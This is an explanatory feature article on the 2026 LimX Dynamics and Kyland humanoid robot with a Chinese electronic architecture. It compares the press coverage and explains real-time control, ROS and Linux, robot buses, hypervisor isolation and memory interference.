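# China's humanoid robot with a fully domestic electronic architecture

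## What was unveiled in Yichang, and what is a robot's electronic architecture?

On 28 September 2026, LimX Dynamics and Kyland Technology presented a humanoid robot in Yichang, Hubei province, that runs on what they call a domestic electronic architecture. LimX (逐际动力), a robot maker from Shenzhen, built the body and the software that serves as the robot's brain. Kyland (东土科技), a listed Beijing company that specialises in industrial networking, supplied the layer between the brain and the motors: an operating system, an internal network, programming tools and an AI chip. This layer was the new part. Chinese manufacturers have long relied largely on foreign software, networks and processors for it, according to *人形机器人装上国产“神经系统”* (2026), a report published the day after the launch by the financial news site 金融界.

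Humanoid robots are no longer rare in China. The research firm IDC, cited in the same report, counted nearly 25,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. More than 19,000 of those went to the Chinese market.

The two companies set out their division of labour in a joint announcement, published in 财经网's *逐际动力与东土科技发布全国首个搭载国产电子架构的人形机器人* (2026). LimX lists three core technologies: designing and manufacturing the body, connecting a robot's "big brain" (planning) with its "small brain" (movement), and a system called COSA (Cognitive OS of Agents). LimX released COSA in January 2026. LimX Dynamics' *LimX COSA, the First-of-Its Kind Agentic OS for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes it as software that combines high-level cognition with whole-body motion control. In the announcement, the companies call Kyland's contribution the "nervous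 system".

LimX had already used this metaphor in January, when it described COSA as giving robots a "neural system". In September the term was applied to Kyland's architecture instead. A workable distinction is that COSA determines what the robot should do and how its body should move, while Kyland's layer runs the programs on time and carries their commands to the joints. The exact boundary is not public, as the companies mention "system-level adaptation" of the whole machine but give no detail on which parts of COSA run on Kyland's operating system.

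They also gave no model name, and neither did press reports of the launch. LimX Dynamics lists two humanoids among its products, Oli and Luna, alongside a modular series called TRON. Oli is 165 centimetres tall and weighs about 55 kilograms. LimX's specification sheet for Oli lists an education version with two computers, one built around the RK3588 chip from China's Rockchip to control motion, and Nvidia's Orin NX for perception. If the Yichang robot was an Oli of that kind, the claim of an all-Chinese architecture can be true only if LimX replaced at least the Nvidia part. Luna came out in May 2026 for shopping malls, tourist sites and exhibitions. The Yichang robot could be an Oli, a Luna or a one-off machine.

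The companies' own description would fit a one-off robot. They write that LimX's technology gives the architecture a "validation platform", meaning a complete robot to test it on, and their announcement mentions no price or delivery date. Gasgoo's *LimX Dynamics' Zhang Wei* (2026) reports that Zhang, LimX's founder, told a company event around the start of December that none of the humanoids now on view will be the ones businesses eventually use at scale, and that their purpose is to verify technology and explore possible uses. He was speaking of the whole industry, but his remark applies to the Yichang robot too.

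### The four parts

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. 中国电子报's *编辑选择* (2026), a product guide from the trade newspaper China Electronics News, describes it as a closed loop of perception, cognition, decision, action and feedback. A chatbot can handle cognition and decision, but sensing and acting in the physical world require hardware, and something has to connect that hardware to the system that makes the decisions.

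The electronic architecture is that connection. For the Yichang robot it has four components, which Kyland's side of the story gives in most detail. They appear in 证券时报's *首台国产化电子架构具身机器人正式发布*, an unsigned company report in the Securities Times, a financial newspaper:

- Intewell (鸿道), Kyland's operating system for industrial machines, which decides what program runs on the robot's computer and when.
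- AUTBUS, a bus, meaning the shared wiring and rules by which the computer exchanges data with the joints and sensors. It follows an international standard whose drafting China led.
- MaVIEW, Kyland's software tool for programming industrial control and AI agents.
- A "fully domestic AI processor chip", with neither a model number nor a manufacturer.

This breakdown is one company's, and it is fairly new. In June 2026 Kyland told investors that it offered robot makers an architecture consisting of "OS + bus + controller", according to 钛媒体's *东土科技：公司在物理AI和具身智能领域已进行系统性布局*. By September Kyland had dropped the controller from the list and added the tools and the AI chip. Other Chinese firms work on the same layer under other names. CCPIT's *China advances embodied intelligence with self-reliant AI infrastructure* (2026) describes several developers' work on the chips, operating systems and control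 architectures that turn AI output into smooth movement, and calls the whole a "computing stack".

The list does not include motors, gears, batteries, cameras or the AI models themselves, so a robot could have a wholly Chinese electronic architecture in this sense and still contain many foreign parts.

### What happens when someone pushes the robot

Suppose a passer-by bumps into a standing humanoid from behind. The companies have not published the Yichang robot's control design, so this example describes how legged robots generally respond, using Oli's dimensions where numbers help.

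The robot detects the push with its inertial measurement unit, a small sensor in the body that measures rotation and acceleration. Sensors in the joints measure the angles of the ankles, knees and hips. These readings travel over the bus to the computer, where the operating system has to start the balance program on time, ahead of the computer's other tasks. The program estimates how far and how fast the body is tipping, then selects a response, such as pressing down with the toes, bending at the hips or taking a step. Some developers write this program as equations and others train a neural network to do it, but either way it outputs a target number for each joint. The targets travel back over the bus to the joints, where a small circuit called the motor drive converts each one into an electric current. The current turns the motor, the foot presses on the floor, and the body shifts. The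 sensors measure the shift, and the cycle repeats.

Engineers call this cycle of reading sensors, computing a command and driving the motors a control loop. A humanoid's motor control commonly repeats it hundreds or thousands of times a second. The AI that recognises objects and plans tasks runs far more slowly and usually plays no part in the robot's first reaction to a push, though it may plan a path around the person a second later.

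A rough calculation shows how much time the robot has to respond to a push. It treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum of 55 kilograms with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor (an assumed height). A firm shove of 20 newton-seconds moves the body forward at 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36 metres per second. To come to rest, the robot must get its support under what roboticists call the capture point. This point lies ahead of the centre of mass by the speed multiplied by √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. The square root is 0.30 seconds here, so the capture point is about 11 centimetres in front of the ankles. If the toes reach 13 centimetres forward, the robot can keep its balance by pressing down with them.

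But if the robot does not respond, the capture point moves away from it, and the distance grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.30 seconds. After a tenth of a second the capture point is at 15 centimetres, beyond the toes, and the robot has to step, or it falls if there is no room to step.

The talk of microseconds around this launch is not entirely excessive, even though, by the same arithmetic, a delay of one millisecond moves the point by less than half a millimetre. A program on an overloaded computer can stall for tens of milliseconds, and several stalls can come close together. The joints also tolerate delay much less well than the body as a whole. A motor drive commonly keeps applying its last command until a new one arrives, and LimX Dynamics gives a maximum motor torque of 150 newton-metres for the 165-centimetre versions of Oli and 250 for the taller one. A command that was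 right when it was issued can drive the joint past its target if it stays in force too long. The next correction then has to undo the error, and if that comes late too, the limb starts to shake.

This is why engineers distinguish a real-time system from a fast one. A real-time, or deterministic, system finishes its work within a fixed deadline every time. A loop that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond for each cycle. One computer might finish a cycle in 0.2 milliseconds on average but take 20 milliseconds once in 10,000 cycles, while another always takes 0.8. The first is nearly four times as fast on average, but it misses its deadline about every ten seconds, and the second never does. The first would be the better choice for rendering a web page, but the second would be better for keeping a 55-kilogram machine upright next to people.

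金融界 gives the Yichang robot's "deterministic real-time communication frequency" as up to 4 kilohertz, or one data exchange every 250 microseconds. 证券时报's company report promises coordination of vision and control within milliseconds, and a response in microseconds for the lowest level of motion control. These figures are plausible, but 4 kilohertz is a communication rate, and the balance program doesn't necessarily compute 4,000 new answers a second. More importantly, "up to" makes it a best-case figure, which can't support a claim of determinism because that claim concerns the worst case. Supporting it would take a measurement of the longest delay over many hours of running with the AI chip under heavy load, which the launch reports don't include.

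The AI workload matters because it is heavy and irregular. A vision model may suddenly need a lot of memory and processor time just when the balance program is due to run. Kyland calls its approach 隔离融合, roughly "isolated but integrated": control and AI share the architecture, but the AI should be unable to delay the control loop. Staff of a state testing center tested the robot under joint damage, cyberattacks and virus implantation. The press reported that it kept operating safely, but did not mention how heavily the AI was loaded at the time.

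Stopping can also be a sensible response to a shove. Luna automatically stops moving when it senses someone pulling it or an abnormal loss of balance, according to CnTechPost's *LimX Dynamics launches LimX Luna humanoid robot, targeting commercial interaction market* (2026). Whether a robot stops or catches its balance, the architecture has to get the decision to the joints before it is out of date.

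### How many sources are there?

News of the launch spread quickly, and there are reports in Chinese, English and Russian. Most of them are based on two texts.

One of these is the report by CCTV, the state broadcaster, which Science and Technology Daily republished with its reporters' names. In *全球首台！搭载全国产化电子架构的具身智能机器人亮相*, 许 and 魏 (2026) announce the "world's first" embodied AI robot with a fully domestic electronic architecture. They mention neither Kyland nor LimX. The other is the joint announcement in which the companies call the robot the first *in China*.

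The companies' joint announcement makes a narrower claim than CCTV does in three ways. It claims a first for China, not the world, though this is probably the least important difference, since a fully Chinese architecture was always likely to appear in China first. It claims a first only among humanoids, whereas CCTV refers to an "embodied AI robot", a category that includes wheeled machines and robot dogs. And its headline claim calls the architecture "domestic" (国产), whereas CCTV calls it "fully domestic" (全国产化), although the announcement later credits Kyland with "fully domestic" capability. The wording of a press release may not mean much, but this is the only one of these accounts to which LimX put its name.

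Kyland seems to prefer the broader version. The company report in 证券时报 also includes the phrase "world's first", and it shares whole sentences with the CCTV text: the opening, the definition of electronic architecture, most of the passage on the security test, the paragraph about sovereignty and the closing line. 许 and 魏 write that "the fully domestic electronic architecture robot" passed its tests, and the newspaper uses the same words but adds Kyland's name in front. The report mentions LimX only once, in a list of partners in an industry alliance.

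钛媒体's *全球首台，搭载全国产化电子架构的具身智能机器人亮相*, a news flash that credits CCTV, carried the first part of the text at 10:21. The Securities Times report followed at 14:26, so CCTV did not take the text from the newspaper. The newspaper may have taken it from CCTV and added the material on Kyland. More likely, both worked from a text that Kyland or the event's organisers had handed out, since the company's name and products fit naturally into the shared sentences. This is an inference, as neither outlet says so. Either way, the two reports use the same sentences and count as only one source for confirming the claims.

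The later coverage mostly adds copies:

- Global Times' *World’s first embodied AI robot with fully domestic electronic architecture unveiled* (2026) retells CCTV in English, again without either company's name. It attributes the technical description to "the developers", which is more candid than the Chinese original's "it is reported". Its own contribution is an interview with Li Qingdu of the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology. Li explains why a domestic architecture matters, and does not claim to have examined the robot.
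- 新华网's *搭载全国产化电子架构的具身智能机器人亮相* (2026) is the CCTV text once more, on the site of the state news agency Xinhua, ten days later. "World's first" has gone from the headline and is still there in the first sentence.
- 紫牛新闻's *装上国产“神经中枢”，全球首台全自研电子架构具身机器人来了* (2026), from the Yangtse Evening Post group, follows the Kyland version and raises it to "100%" domestic. It too leaves out that LimX built the robot.

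Later coverage also introduced a claim that appears in neither of the two texts. The Russian site iXBT picked up the story through a Chinese technology site, and the headline of Jin (2026), *Представлен первый в мире человекоподобный робот с полностью китайской электронной архитектурой*, calls the machine the "world's first humanoid robot" with a fully Chinese electronic architecture. This combines CCTV's adjective with the companies' noun. ChinaTechNews' *China Deploys First Humanoid Robot Built on Fully Domestic Electronic Architecture* (2026) attributes the "Chinese first" to Chinese media, then states without attribution that no complete humanoid had run on a fully localised control architecture before. Its headline also has China "deploying" a robot that the makers describe as a validation platform.

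The most useful follow-up is *我国首个搭载国产电子架构的人形机器人发布*, a second Securities Times (证券时报) article, this time with a byline. It uses the narrower "first in China" and attributes the statement about a complete humanoid to the companies. It also reports reservations from within the industry that the architecture has yet to be proven on reliability, developer tools and support, and cost, and that it needs data from more real settings and longer periods of operation.

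The reports are good evidence that the event took place and that LimX and Kyland did what they say they did, since companies rarely issue joint announcements about robots they did not build. They are much weaker evidence for anything that could only be checked by looking inside the machine. SiliconANGLE's *LimX raises $200M to build embodied intelligence for humanoid robotics* (2026) and KrASIA's *LimX Dynamics raises Series B funding* both report that Kyland was among the investors when LimX raised about $200 million in early 2026. Kyland therefore has a stake in the robot as well as in the architecture, and the two companies cannot independently confirm each other's claims.

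Kyland's earlier statements complicate the word "first". On 2 July 2026, nearly three months before Yichang, 第一财经's *东土科技全国产化智能机器人通用电子架构完成适配并实现小批量出货* (2026) reported Kyland's announcement that several Chinese makers of embodied AI robots had finished adapting its fully domestic architecture to their machines, and that the architecture was already shipping in small batches.

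## What do most humanoid robots run on today?

The design that Kyland wants to replace has no single inventor. Robot makers put it together over the past fifteen years or so from parts that already existed: a free operating system first written for PCs, messaging software from a Californian research lab, and wiring from cars and factory machines. Makers differ in the details, and some merge two layers into one, but most humanoids look roughly like this:

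| Layer | Job | Usual hardware | Typical cycles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (the "brain") | Recognises objects, interprets instructions, picks the next step | Computer with a graphics processor, often Nvidia's | 1–10 |
| Movement | Turns the plan into target positions for the limbs | The same computer or a second one | 50–200 |
| Balance (the "cerebellum") | Keeps the robot upright and coordinates its joints | Small general-purpose processor | 500–1,000 |
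| Motor drive | Turns each target into an electric current | Microcontroller in or near the joint | 10,000 or more |

*Helix*, from the Californian robot maker Figure, explains how such layers fit together. The slow layer is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text. It has 7 billion parameters and runs seven to nine times a second. On each run, it writes a list of numbers to memory that the fast layer can read. The list describes what the robot should be trying to do. The fast layer is a network with 80 million parameters that runs 200 times a second, using the latest list without waiting for a new one. Figure trained the two networks on inputs from slightly different moments so that the fast one would learn to work with a plan that is a little out of date.

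Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third network, which controls balance and contact 1,000 times a second. It has only 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. At these rates, the robot corrects its balance more than 100 times each time it updates its plan.

Chinese robotics companies use the terms "brain" and "cerebellum" often but loosely. KrASIA reports that Galbot, a Beijing robot maker, uses "cerebellum" to mean the model that controls the whole body and both hands, and puts a "bridge" between that model and the brain. At the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, according to Gasgoo's *Beijing*, the cerebellum also handles navigation and obstacle avoidance, which many others would assign to the brain. A company's claim to have merged the two is therefore unclear unless it specifies which control loops it means.

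### The software and the wires

Most of these computers run the Linux operating system. Thousands of programmers maintain it, many of them employed by companies such as Intel, Google and Huawei. Robot makers often use Ubuntu, a version of Linux from the British company Canonical.

These robots usually run ROS, the Robot Operating System, on top of Linux. ROS is a collection of open-source libraries and tools that let separate programs exchange data, not an operating system. A camera program, for example, publishes each image under a name, and any program that needs images subscribes to that name. A team can then replace the camera, or the program that recognises objects, without changing the other programs. The Open Source Robotics Foundation, a Californian non-profit, looks after ROS. The current generation, ROS 2, uses an industrial standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service) to deliver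 messages.

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with multipanda_ros2* (2026) describes ROS and ROS 2 as de facto standards for building modular robot software. But for control loops that run 1,000 times a second, it cites custom software, such as the programs German research institutes wrote for their two-armed robots Justin and ARMAR-6. A robot that "runs on ROS" may therefore not use ROS in its fastest loop.

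According to coverage of the Yichang launch, CAN and EtherCAT are the usual foreign choices for connecting a robot's computer to its joints. The German company Bosch developed CAN in the 1980s for car electronics, and Beckhoff, also German, introduced EtherCAT in 2003 for factory machinery. CAN is cheaper, but EtherCAT carries more data. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) presents a 16-kilogram open-source robot with four CAN lines, one for each limb, connected to a mini PC through USB adapters. *AthenaZero* (2026) describes a two-armed robot, built for quick movements, whose computer runs its control loop 1,000 times a second over EtherCAT.

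A chip near the motor runs the fastest control loop locally, so neither bus has to carry it. In a Texas Instruments reference design, one microcontroller runs the current, speed and position loops for six humanoid robot motors on a board smaller than 42 square centimetres.

China's best-known humanoid maker, Unitree, doesn't fit the CAN-or-EtherCAT description very well. Unitree describes motor data as arriving through a serial port in the documentation for its G1 humanoid. Its manual for the IM6014 joint motor specifies RS-485, an American wiring standard from the 1980s on which only one side can transmit at a time. LimX's Oli also uses RS-485, at least for its hands.

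### Inside two Unitree robots

For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches took a G1 apart and examined its software. He works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in finding problems, but his inventory is the most detailed available for a humanoid on sale. The main board carries the RK3588, the same processor that controls Oli's motion, and runs Ubuntu 20.04 with a real-time version of Linux, and ROS 2. He measured the main motion program using about one and a half of the chip's eight cores, and the program that estimates the robot's state using about a third of another, so balancing a humanoid evidently doesn't take a very powerful computer. An unsigned set of developer notes, *hardware specs*, lists the G1's balance loop at 500 cycles a second, which is plausible, though the source is weak.

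Unitree reserves this computer for its own motion software. Customers who buy the education version write their programs on a second one.

The newer H2 Plus is 1.82 metres tall and weighs about 70 kilograms. Unitree lists three computers for it: an Intel Core i5 for the robot's own functions, an Intel Core i7 for customers' programs, and an Nvidia Jetson T5000 module for AI. All three use American processors, whereas the smaller G1 uses a Chinese processor to balance. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a reference humanoid for university labs that combines the H2 Plus body with Nvidia's ROS-based software.

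证券时报 reports that UBTECH, another large Chinese maker, also uses the RK3588. So Yichang's use of a Chinese chip in the balance computer was not new.

### Is Linux too unpredictable?

紫牛新闻's report on the launch, which follows Kyland's version of events, calls the foreign design mature but says it has three inherent faults: insufficient real-time performance, weak security, and a split between intelligence and control. It gives no measurements of these faults.

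The complaint about real-time performance is fair for ordinary Linux. Its kernel (the core of the operating system) shares the processor among many programs and cannot be interrupted during some of its own work. If the balance program is due to run while the kernel is handling a burst of network traffic, for example, the program has to wait, occasionally for several milliseconds.

PREEMPT_RT is a set of changes to Linux that deals with most of this. It makes nearly all of the kernel's work interruptible. It also turns the handling of most hardware signals into tasks with a priority, so the balance program can run ahead of them. If a low-priority task holds a resource the balance program needs, the kernel raises that task's priority until it releases the resource. On well-tuned hardware, the longest delays commonly fall to between tens of microseconds and about 100 microseconds. In a loop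 that runs 1,000 times a second, 100 microseconds is a tenth of each cycle. Developers maintained PREEMPT_RT as a separate patch for about twenty years before it became part of the standard kernel in version 6.12, released in November 2024.

The G1 already has the patch. A comparison with ordinary Linux therefore says little about a robot that laboratories use widely.

Real-time Linux has limits. *LITHE* (2026), which proposes a simpler way to control robots from standard Linux computers, points out that PREEMPT_RT requires expert knowledge of the kernel, tuning for the particular hardware, and control code that avoids ordinary ways of requesting memory. Even then, background tasks can interfere through the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. When another program pushes a lot of data through the cache, it displaces the balance program's data. The processor then has to fetch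 that data again from slower memory, so the balance program can finish late even if it starts on time. A large AI model on the same chip could plausibly make this much worse.

No one has proved an upper limit on delay for the whole of Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, so engineers rely on long measurements instead. A smaller operating system such as Intewell could have an advantage here, but changing the operating system does not by itself stop programs from competing for the chip's cache.

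### Whose fault is the weak security?

The original ROS had almost no protection, so any program that could reach the robot's internal network could read its data and send it commands. ROS 2 can use the security functions of DDS, which check each program's identity with a certificate, limit what it may read or send with a list of permissions, and encrypt the contents. However, these functions are off by default, and somebody has to issue and manage the certificates.

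Makers can neglect even simpler precautions. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 ran a version of ROS 2 whose support had ended in 2023, and that one layer of its encryption used the same fixed key on every robot. He also found that the robot kept connections open to outside servers and sent them audio, images and movement data without the user's explicit consent. According to Unitree's documentation, however, the G1 connects to the cloud only after the user authorises it. These accounts conflict, but they may describe different versions of the software.

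Very few of these weaknesses come from Linux or ROS. Unitree chose the outdated version, the fixed key and the connections. The same goes for two Unitree flaws in the US government's vulnerability database that *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites: a way to inject commands over Bluetooth and a back door in the Go1 robot dog. Mayoral-Vilches also lists weak points involving the Chinese chip, the RK3588: flaws in its Linux drivers and poor documentation of how it protects its start-up process.

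LimX Dynamics has also been careless with security. Its *Oli EDU SDK Development Guide* (2026) gives a simple default password for the Wi-Fi network through which a laptop can command Oli to walk, and a new operating system would not fix that.

Kyland is right that current humanoids are poorly protected, but its case for blaming the foreign architecture is weak. A better argument would be that an operating system with strong isolation can limit the damage once an attacker gets in.

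### The split between AI and control

The G1's education version, the H2 Plus and Oli do have separate computers for the maker's motion software and for other programs. This split adds weight, cost and cables, and data takes longer to get from one program to another. In Figure's system, the plan changes at most nine times a second and the movement updates faster. That is the reverse of how 紫牛新闻 describes the result of the split, as intelligence that computes quickly and movement that can't keep up.

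A Carnegie Mellon University team that works with a G1 spread its software over three computers, partly to keep the heavy AI software away from the control loop. One computer runs the language and vision models, another tracks objects, and the third handles arm planning, control and navigation. Unitree's closed motion computer has a similar benefit, since a customer's faulty program cannot take processor time from the balance program. The closed computer presumably also makes Unitree's software harder to copy.

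Robot makers can already run AI and motion control on a single computer. The Berkeley Humanoid Lite runs its trained walking network and low-level control on a mini PC with a cheap processor, the Intel N95, though the network is small, so this is only a modest example. Intel's *Humanoid Toolkit* is a better one because it supports motion control, computer vision and large AI models on one machine, using Ubuntu, ROS 2 and a PREEMPT_RT kernel. Intel's related *Humanoid* software combines real-time Linux and EtherCAT with AI on the graphics and neural processors built into the main chip. NVIDIA puts CAN connectors directly on the developer kit for its Jetson Thor AI computer.

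Intel's toolkit configuration would use a lot of a walking robot's power, though. It includes a separate graphics card that can draw 150 watts. The H2 Plus runs for about three hours on a 0.972 kilowatt-hour battery, so the whole robot averages roughly 324 watts, and the card could use nearly half of that.

A list of supported components also doesn't show that the balance loop meets its deadlines while a large model runs beside it. Meeting those deadlines is the hard part, and any advantage Kyland has would be there. Putting AI and control on one computer is not new, and Kyland's own phrase "isolated but integrated" implies that the two still need to be kept apart.

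### Why makers keep choosing it

Price is the obvious reason to use Linux and ROS. Both are free, and the ROS licence lets companies build commercial products on it. *LITHE* describes the commercial alternatives for developing real-time control, such as those from dSPACE and Speedgoat, as prohibitively expensive.

The existing code probably matters more. A start-up that uses ROS gets working programs for mapping, navigation and arm planning on its first day. ros_control, a widely used add-on, lets the same control code run on different robots. Universities teach ROS, so the company can hire graduates who know it. When something breaks, there is a fair chance someone has already posted the answer online. CAN and EtherCAT have a similar advantage because makers can buy compatible motor drives and chips from many suppliers.

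In NVIDIA's announcement, Steve Cousins of the Stanford Robotics Center says that robotics "moves fastest when researchers can build on open platforms". He is not a neutral source, since he was endorsing a product and used to run Willow Garage, the lab where much of ROS was developed. But Unitree and LimX seem to agree with him, because both offer customers an interface that works with ROS 2.

All this makes the design hard to replace one piece at a time. 证券时报 notes that replacing an architecture is harder than replacing a chip because engineers have to rewrite the operating system, the communication protocol and the robot's control software together, and testing takes longer.

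LimX Dynamics has done extra work to keep Oli compatible with ROS and with MoveIt, a popular program for planning arm movements. In some of Oli's joints several motors work together, which LimX describes as a poor fit for both. The robot's controller therefore converts these joints into a simpler model with one motor per joint, so customers' programs don't have to account for the difference. Customers who have written software for Oli will probably expect the same compatibility from any LimX robot that runs on Kyland's architecture.

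## How does the operating system let AI and motor control share one computer?

Robot makers that adopt Intewell can probably keep much of their Linux software. *Product Overview*, a specification page from KLG Smartec, which markets the system, lists Linux and Windows among the systems that can run beside Intewell's real-time programs on one machine. In a November statement that appears in e-works' *东土科技发起筹建工信部工业操作系统标准工作组并亮相2026工业操作系统大会*, Kyland also says Intewell can combine several operating systems. The architecture can therefore host Linux and ROS, although the launch reports present it as an alternative to them, and LimX could keep its ROS-compatible interface on it.

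The companies have not stated whether the Yichang robot runs Linux in this way. It probably does, because most AI developers write for Linux, and porting the software that supports a large vision or language model to another operating system takes a lot of work for little benefit. If so, the architecture uses Linux for the AI but not for the control loop.

Kyland launched Intewell as a platform for robots on 29 May 2025, with the robotics company Ti5 Robot and the chip designer Hygon as fellow backers. According to KrASIA's *China launches Intewell OS for robots*, it cuts cost and power use by running motion control and AI on a single chip, though the article gives no figures for the savings. It supports both Chinese and foreign chips. The underlying system has been in development for more than 20 years, according to a KLG Smartec page. A nearly identical KLG Smartec page calls the product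 Winux-RT and lists its developer as Kedong (Guangzhou), a wholly owned Kyland subsidiary.

证券时报 describes the 2025 design as fusing a robot's big brain and small brain. Kyland's other phrase, "isolated but integrated", is more accurate. 紫牛新闻 explains that this means AI decisions and motion control can run independently and still cooperate closely. The two remain separate programs with very different needs. Red Hat, the American Linux company, likewise says that in humanoids generally, the control system needs guaranteed deadlines, the AI needs as much computing as it can get, and both have to fit in a body with limited power and cooling. Engineers call such a machine a mixed-criticality system, because some programs on its shared hardware can do far more harm than others if they fail.

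Much of the solution comes from aircraft computers, which have the same problem. SYSGO's *RTOS & Hypervisor* describes PikeOS, a competitor of Intewell that grew out of the avionics standard ARINC 653. PikeOS gives each program a fixed share of processor time, keeps the programs' memory and devices separate, and lets them communicate only through controlled channels.

### Dividing the cores and the memory

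Intewell makes this division with a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems that controls which parts of the machine each can use. On a chip with eight processor cores, such as the RK3588, the hypervisor could reserve two cores for motor control and give the other six to Linux. Linux would then detect only six cores when it starts and have no way to run anything on the other two.

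The hypervisor divides the memory in a similar way. Whenever a program uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in tables that the hypervisor maintains, and the tables for Linux contain no entries for the control programs' memory. If a faulty AI program tries to write there, the processor blocks the attempt and alerts the hypervisor. Graphics processors and network cards can read and write memory without going through a core, so separate hardware, the IOMMU, checks the addresses they use.

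TenAsys' *INtime® RTOS 数据表* (2024) gives a commercial example with four cores. Two cores have their own memory and input-output devices and do only time-critical control. The other two run Windows and handle networking, databases and the user interface. INtime and Windows each start on their own share of the machine, without a hypervisor.

The division also keeps a crash in one system from stopping the others. On the hypervisor that Intel describes in *Real-Time Systems Hypervisor*, one operating system can restart while the others keep running. A humanoid with this arrangement could stay standing if its AI went down for a minute, but it would have no tasks to carry out until the AI restarted.

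Reserving cores for motor control wastes processing time. If the balance program uses its core for 200 microseconds in every 1,000, the core is idle 80% of the time, and Linux can't use it. Mayoral-Vilches's measurements of the Unitree G1 suggest that motion software needs a little under two cores of an RK3588, so a cautious designer would reserve three and leave five for the AI. A hypervisor can also share one core by giving each side fixed time slots, which wastes less but requires constant switching. KLG Smartec lists scheduling by both priority and timing for Intewell's hypervisor, so Kyland could use either method. The method used in the Yichang robot is not public.

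KLG Smartec also says Intewell's kernel has under 10,000 lines of code and is easy to verify. That is tiny compared with Linux, and it is an advantage because people can review 10,000 lines thoroughly. But the figure presumably leaves out the drivers, the network software and the file system, and a bug in the driver for the joint network could stop the legs just as a kernel bug could.

### Which delays does this remove?

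Suppose the balance program needs 200 microseconds of processor time in each 1,000-microsecond cycle. It can start up to 800 microseconds into the cycle and still finish on time. If AI work on the same core delays its start by 900 microseconds, the program finishes 100 microseconds after its deadline, and the joints keep following their old commands in the meantime.

If the AI runs on other cores, this delay disappears. The delay from the Linux kernel doing work on the AI's behalf, such as handling a burst of camera data, also disappears because Linux no longer runs on the motor control core.

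The balance program may still share its core with other control programs, and Intewell decides between them by priority. It has 256 priority levels, far more than a robot is likely to need, and a program with a higher priority interrupts one with a lower priority. Engineers can calculate the worst case in advance. Suppose a joint-protection check has a higher priority than the balance program and takes 20 microseconds, once every 200. Suppose also that a logging program with a low priority sometimes holds a resource the balance program needs, for at most 30 microseconds. The longest time R that the balance program can take to finish is then

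R = 30 + 200 + 20 × ⌈R/200⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. R appears on both sides because a longer wait gives the check more chances to interrupt. Starting from 230 microseconds, the right-hand side comes to 270, and putting in 270 gives 270 again, so that is the answer. The program always finishes with at least 730 microseconds to spare.

The delay stays at 30 microseconds only if no other program can interrupt the logging program while it holds the resource. Intewell offers two standard protections, priority inheritance and a priority ceiling. Real-time Linux also has priority inheritance, so that feature is no reason to switch. A priority ceiling raises the logging program's priority as soon as it takes the resource, before a more important program has to wait.

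The main benefit of isolation is that the equation has no term for the AI. However, the equation uses a fixed 200 microseconds for the balance program's own work, and the AI can change that time when both run on the same chip.

### Getting a plan across

The AI still has to send its plans to the control programs. KLG Smartec lists an "internal virtual data bus" that carries data between the systems on one machine. This bus is software, separate from the AUTBUS wiring that leads to the joints. The page does not describe how the bus works, but such channels commonly use a small region of memory that both sides can access. TenAsys, for example, uses shared memory when its system runs on a hypervisor.

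A badly designed channel can undo the isolation. A simple design uses a lock, which lets only one program use the shared region at a time. Suppose the AI program takes the lock and starts writing new targets for 30 joints, and Linux then pauses it for 900 microseconds to do something else. The balance program has to wait for the lock, so it finishes at 1,100 microseconds again, even though it has its own core. Without a lock, the balance program might read the left leg's targets from the new plan and the right leg's from the old one.

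A better method is to keep several copies of the plan. The AI writes to a copy that no other program is using, then changes a single number that identifies the latest complete version. The balance program reads that number and uses the matching copy, so it never waits and never gets half a plan. Each copy can also include the time the AI wrote it. A planner that runs eight times a second should deliver a plan every 125 milliseconds. If the latest plan is half a second old, something has gone wrong with the AI, and the control program can make the robot stand still.

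The channel can also restrict what the AI sends. For instance, it might accept target positions but reject direct commands for motor current. However, a correctly delivered target can still be dangerous, and isolation does not prevent that.

Other Chinese developers have already built systems like this. *工智机产品使用Xenomai在算控一体场景的应用* (宋) describes a 2022 industrial computer from the company Sinsegye. It assigns each type of application to its own core, exchanges data through shared memory, and keeps controlling machines when the desktop system restarts or crashes. It can use AI processors from Nvidia or from China's Cambricon. The slides list 125 microseconds, apparently the control cycle, with timing that varies by less than 30 microseconds. The computer's isolation looks much like Kyland's, but its real-time side uses Xenomai, an open-source addition to Linux, so it would not meet Kyland's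 standard of "fully domestic".

### The delays that remain

Even when the AI and the balance program run on separate cores, they usually share main memory and often part of the cache. Suppose the balance program takes 200 microseconds, with 80 spent calculating and 120 waiting for data from memory. If the AI's traffic makes each memory request take three times as long, the balance program needs 80 + 3 × 120 = 440 microseconds, more than twice as long as before, even though no other program has used its core or accessed its data.

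The balance program has 1,000 microseconds, so this does no harm. Ignoring the other programs on the core, memory would have to become nearly eight times slower before the balance program missed its deadline. But a program that did the same work in every 250-microsecond communication cycle, the fastest in the launch reports, would miss its deadline if memory became just over 40% slower. So isolating cores may be enough for an ordinary balance loop but not at the speeds Kyland advertises.

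A large AI model can produce this much traffic. The vision-language model in Figure's Helix has 7 billion parameters. If each parameter takes one byte, reading them all eight times a second moves 56 gigabytes per second through memory. Nvidia's Orin NX, the module in the education version of Oli, can move about 102 gigabytes per second.

Engineers have two main remedies. One is to partition the cache so that the AI's data can't push out the control program's, though this leaves each side with a smaller cache. The other is to limit the AI's memory traffic. For example, memory that moves 50 gigabytes a second can carry 5 megabytes in each 100-microsecond window. The hypervisor might allow the AI's cores 4 megabytes per window and pause them when they reach the limit, so that the control program always has some capacity left.

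Researchers are actively studying how to ration memory bandwidth and partition the cache. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) treats the two together, and *H-MBR* (2025) puts the bandwidth rationing in the hypervisor. *SP-IMPact* (2025) is a framework for analysing and reducing the interference that remains even when each system has a fixed share of the cores and memory.

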